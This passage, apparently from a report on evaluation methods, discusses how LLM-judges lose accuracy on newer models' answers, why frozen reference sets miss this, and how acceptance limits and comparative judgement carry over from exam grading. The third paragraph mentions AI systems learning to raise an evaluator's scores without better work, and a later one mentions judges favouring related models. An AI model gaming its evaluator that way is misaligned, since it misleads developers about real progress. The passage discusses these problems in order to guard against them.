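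Evaluators can also become less accurate when they judge answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained evaluators to pick the correct answer from a pair. Some trained on answers from a weaker, mostly older group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Others trained on answers from a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. On mathematics, every evaluator trained on the weaker group's answers was less accurate when it judged the stronger group's.

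Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training, not from the answers being harder to judge. The retrained evaluators judged the older answers about as well as their predecessors had. A reference set of only old answers would therefore not reveal the problem, because an outdated evaluator still does well on the kind of answers it trained on. Singh and colleagues also found that nearly all the evaluators did worse on questions absent from their training, so good results on familiar questions don't reliably predict results on new ones.

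Developers also train AI systems to earn high scores from an evaluator, and a system may learn to raise its scores without doing better work. A frozen reference set cannot reveal this, since its responses predate the training. The evaluator would score them as before, and the rise in live scores would look like a real improvement. Zhang and Yang tested a mild version by revising proposals through six rounds of an evaluator's feedback. They found no moderate or large gain specific to that evaluator, but training a system on thousands of scores gives it far more opportunity to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses.

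To protect against both problems, people should score a sample of current outputs at each change of evaluator. They should also rescore some of the old reference responses, without labels marking them as old, because human raters may have drifted too. This costs more than running the evaluator on a fixed set of old responses, but human scores on 100 current outputs could reveal a large gap that thousands of rescorings of old ones would miss.

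### Predictions, direct comparisons and acceptance limits

England's cohort predictions carry over poorly to AI evaluation. They depend on the population changing little from year to year, but AI systems can improve quickly, and the scores are supposed to measure that improvement. If a developer moved the pass mark so that the same share of answers always passed, the stronger group in Singh and colleagues' study would look no better than the weaker one, despite solving about twice as many problems.

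However, a frozen AI system can serve as a cohort that never changes. It can answer last year's prompts and this year's without learning or getting tired in between, so if a fixed evaluator scores both sets of answers, any difference in scores comes from the prompts or from chance. A developer can equate two sets of prompts this way without anchor questions, provided the frozen systems used cover a wide enough range of ability.

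Comparative judgement suits AI outputs better than exam scripts because old and new AI systems can answer the same prompts. The judge then doesn't have to allow for differences in question difficulty, which examiners do unreliably.

When an evaluator compares two outputs, its harshness cancels out, as a human judge's does, but a change in its criteria can still affect the result. Zhang and Yang cite research suggesting that an evaluator can also favour a related model's output, so a new evaluator might prefer the newest system from its own family. Having another company's model judge the same pairs would help reveal such a preference.

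Acceptance limits carry over only if the developer compares each new evaluator with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. If each of 16 new evaluators could be up to 0.15 standard deviations more lenient than the last, the total shift could reach 2.4 standard deviations without any evaluator exceeding the limit. If every evaluator must also stay within 0.15 of the same human scores, any two can differ by at most 0.30 on the reference set.

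The limit relative to human scores makes sense only while those scores are the better standard. In Sunkavalli's study they mostly were. On three of the four sets of American essays, the two trained raters were closer to each other than the best evaluator was to the human scores. On the fourth, the best evaluator's typical error was 2.63 points, slightly less than the typical difference of 2.74 points between the two raters. If evaluators become more accurate than individual raters, a rule based on agreement will start to reject improvements. Developers can delay this by using questions with answers they can check, as Singh and colleagues did, and by having several experts review the cases where a new evaluator and the old human scores disagree most. For work with no checkable answer, such as an essay, the experts' agreed judgement would still define the scale, so an evaluator could be more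 consistent than the experts but could not be shown to be more correct.
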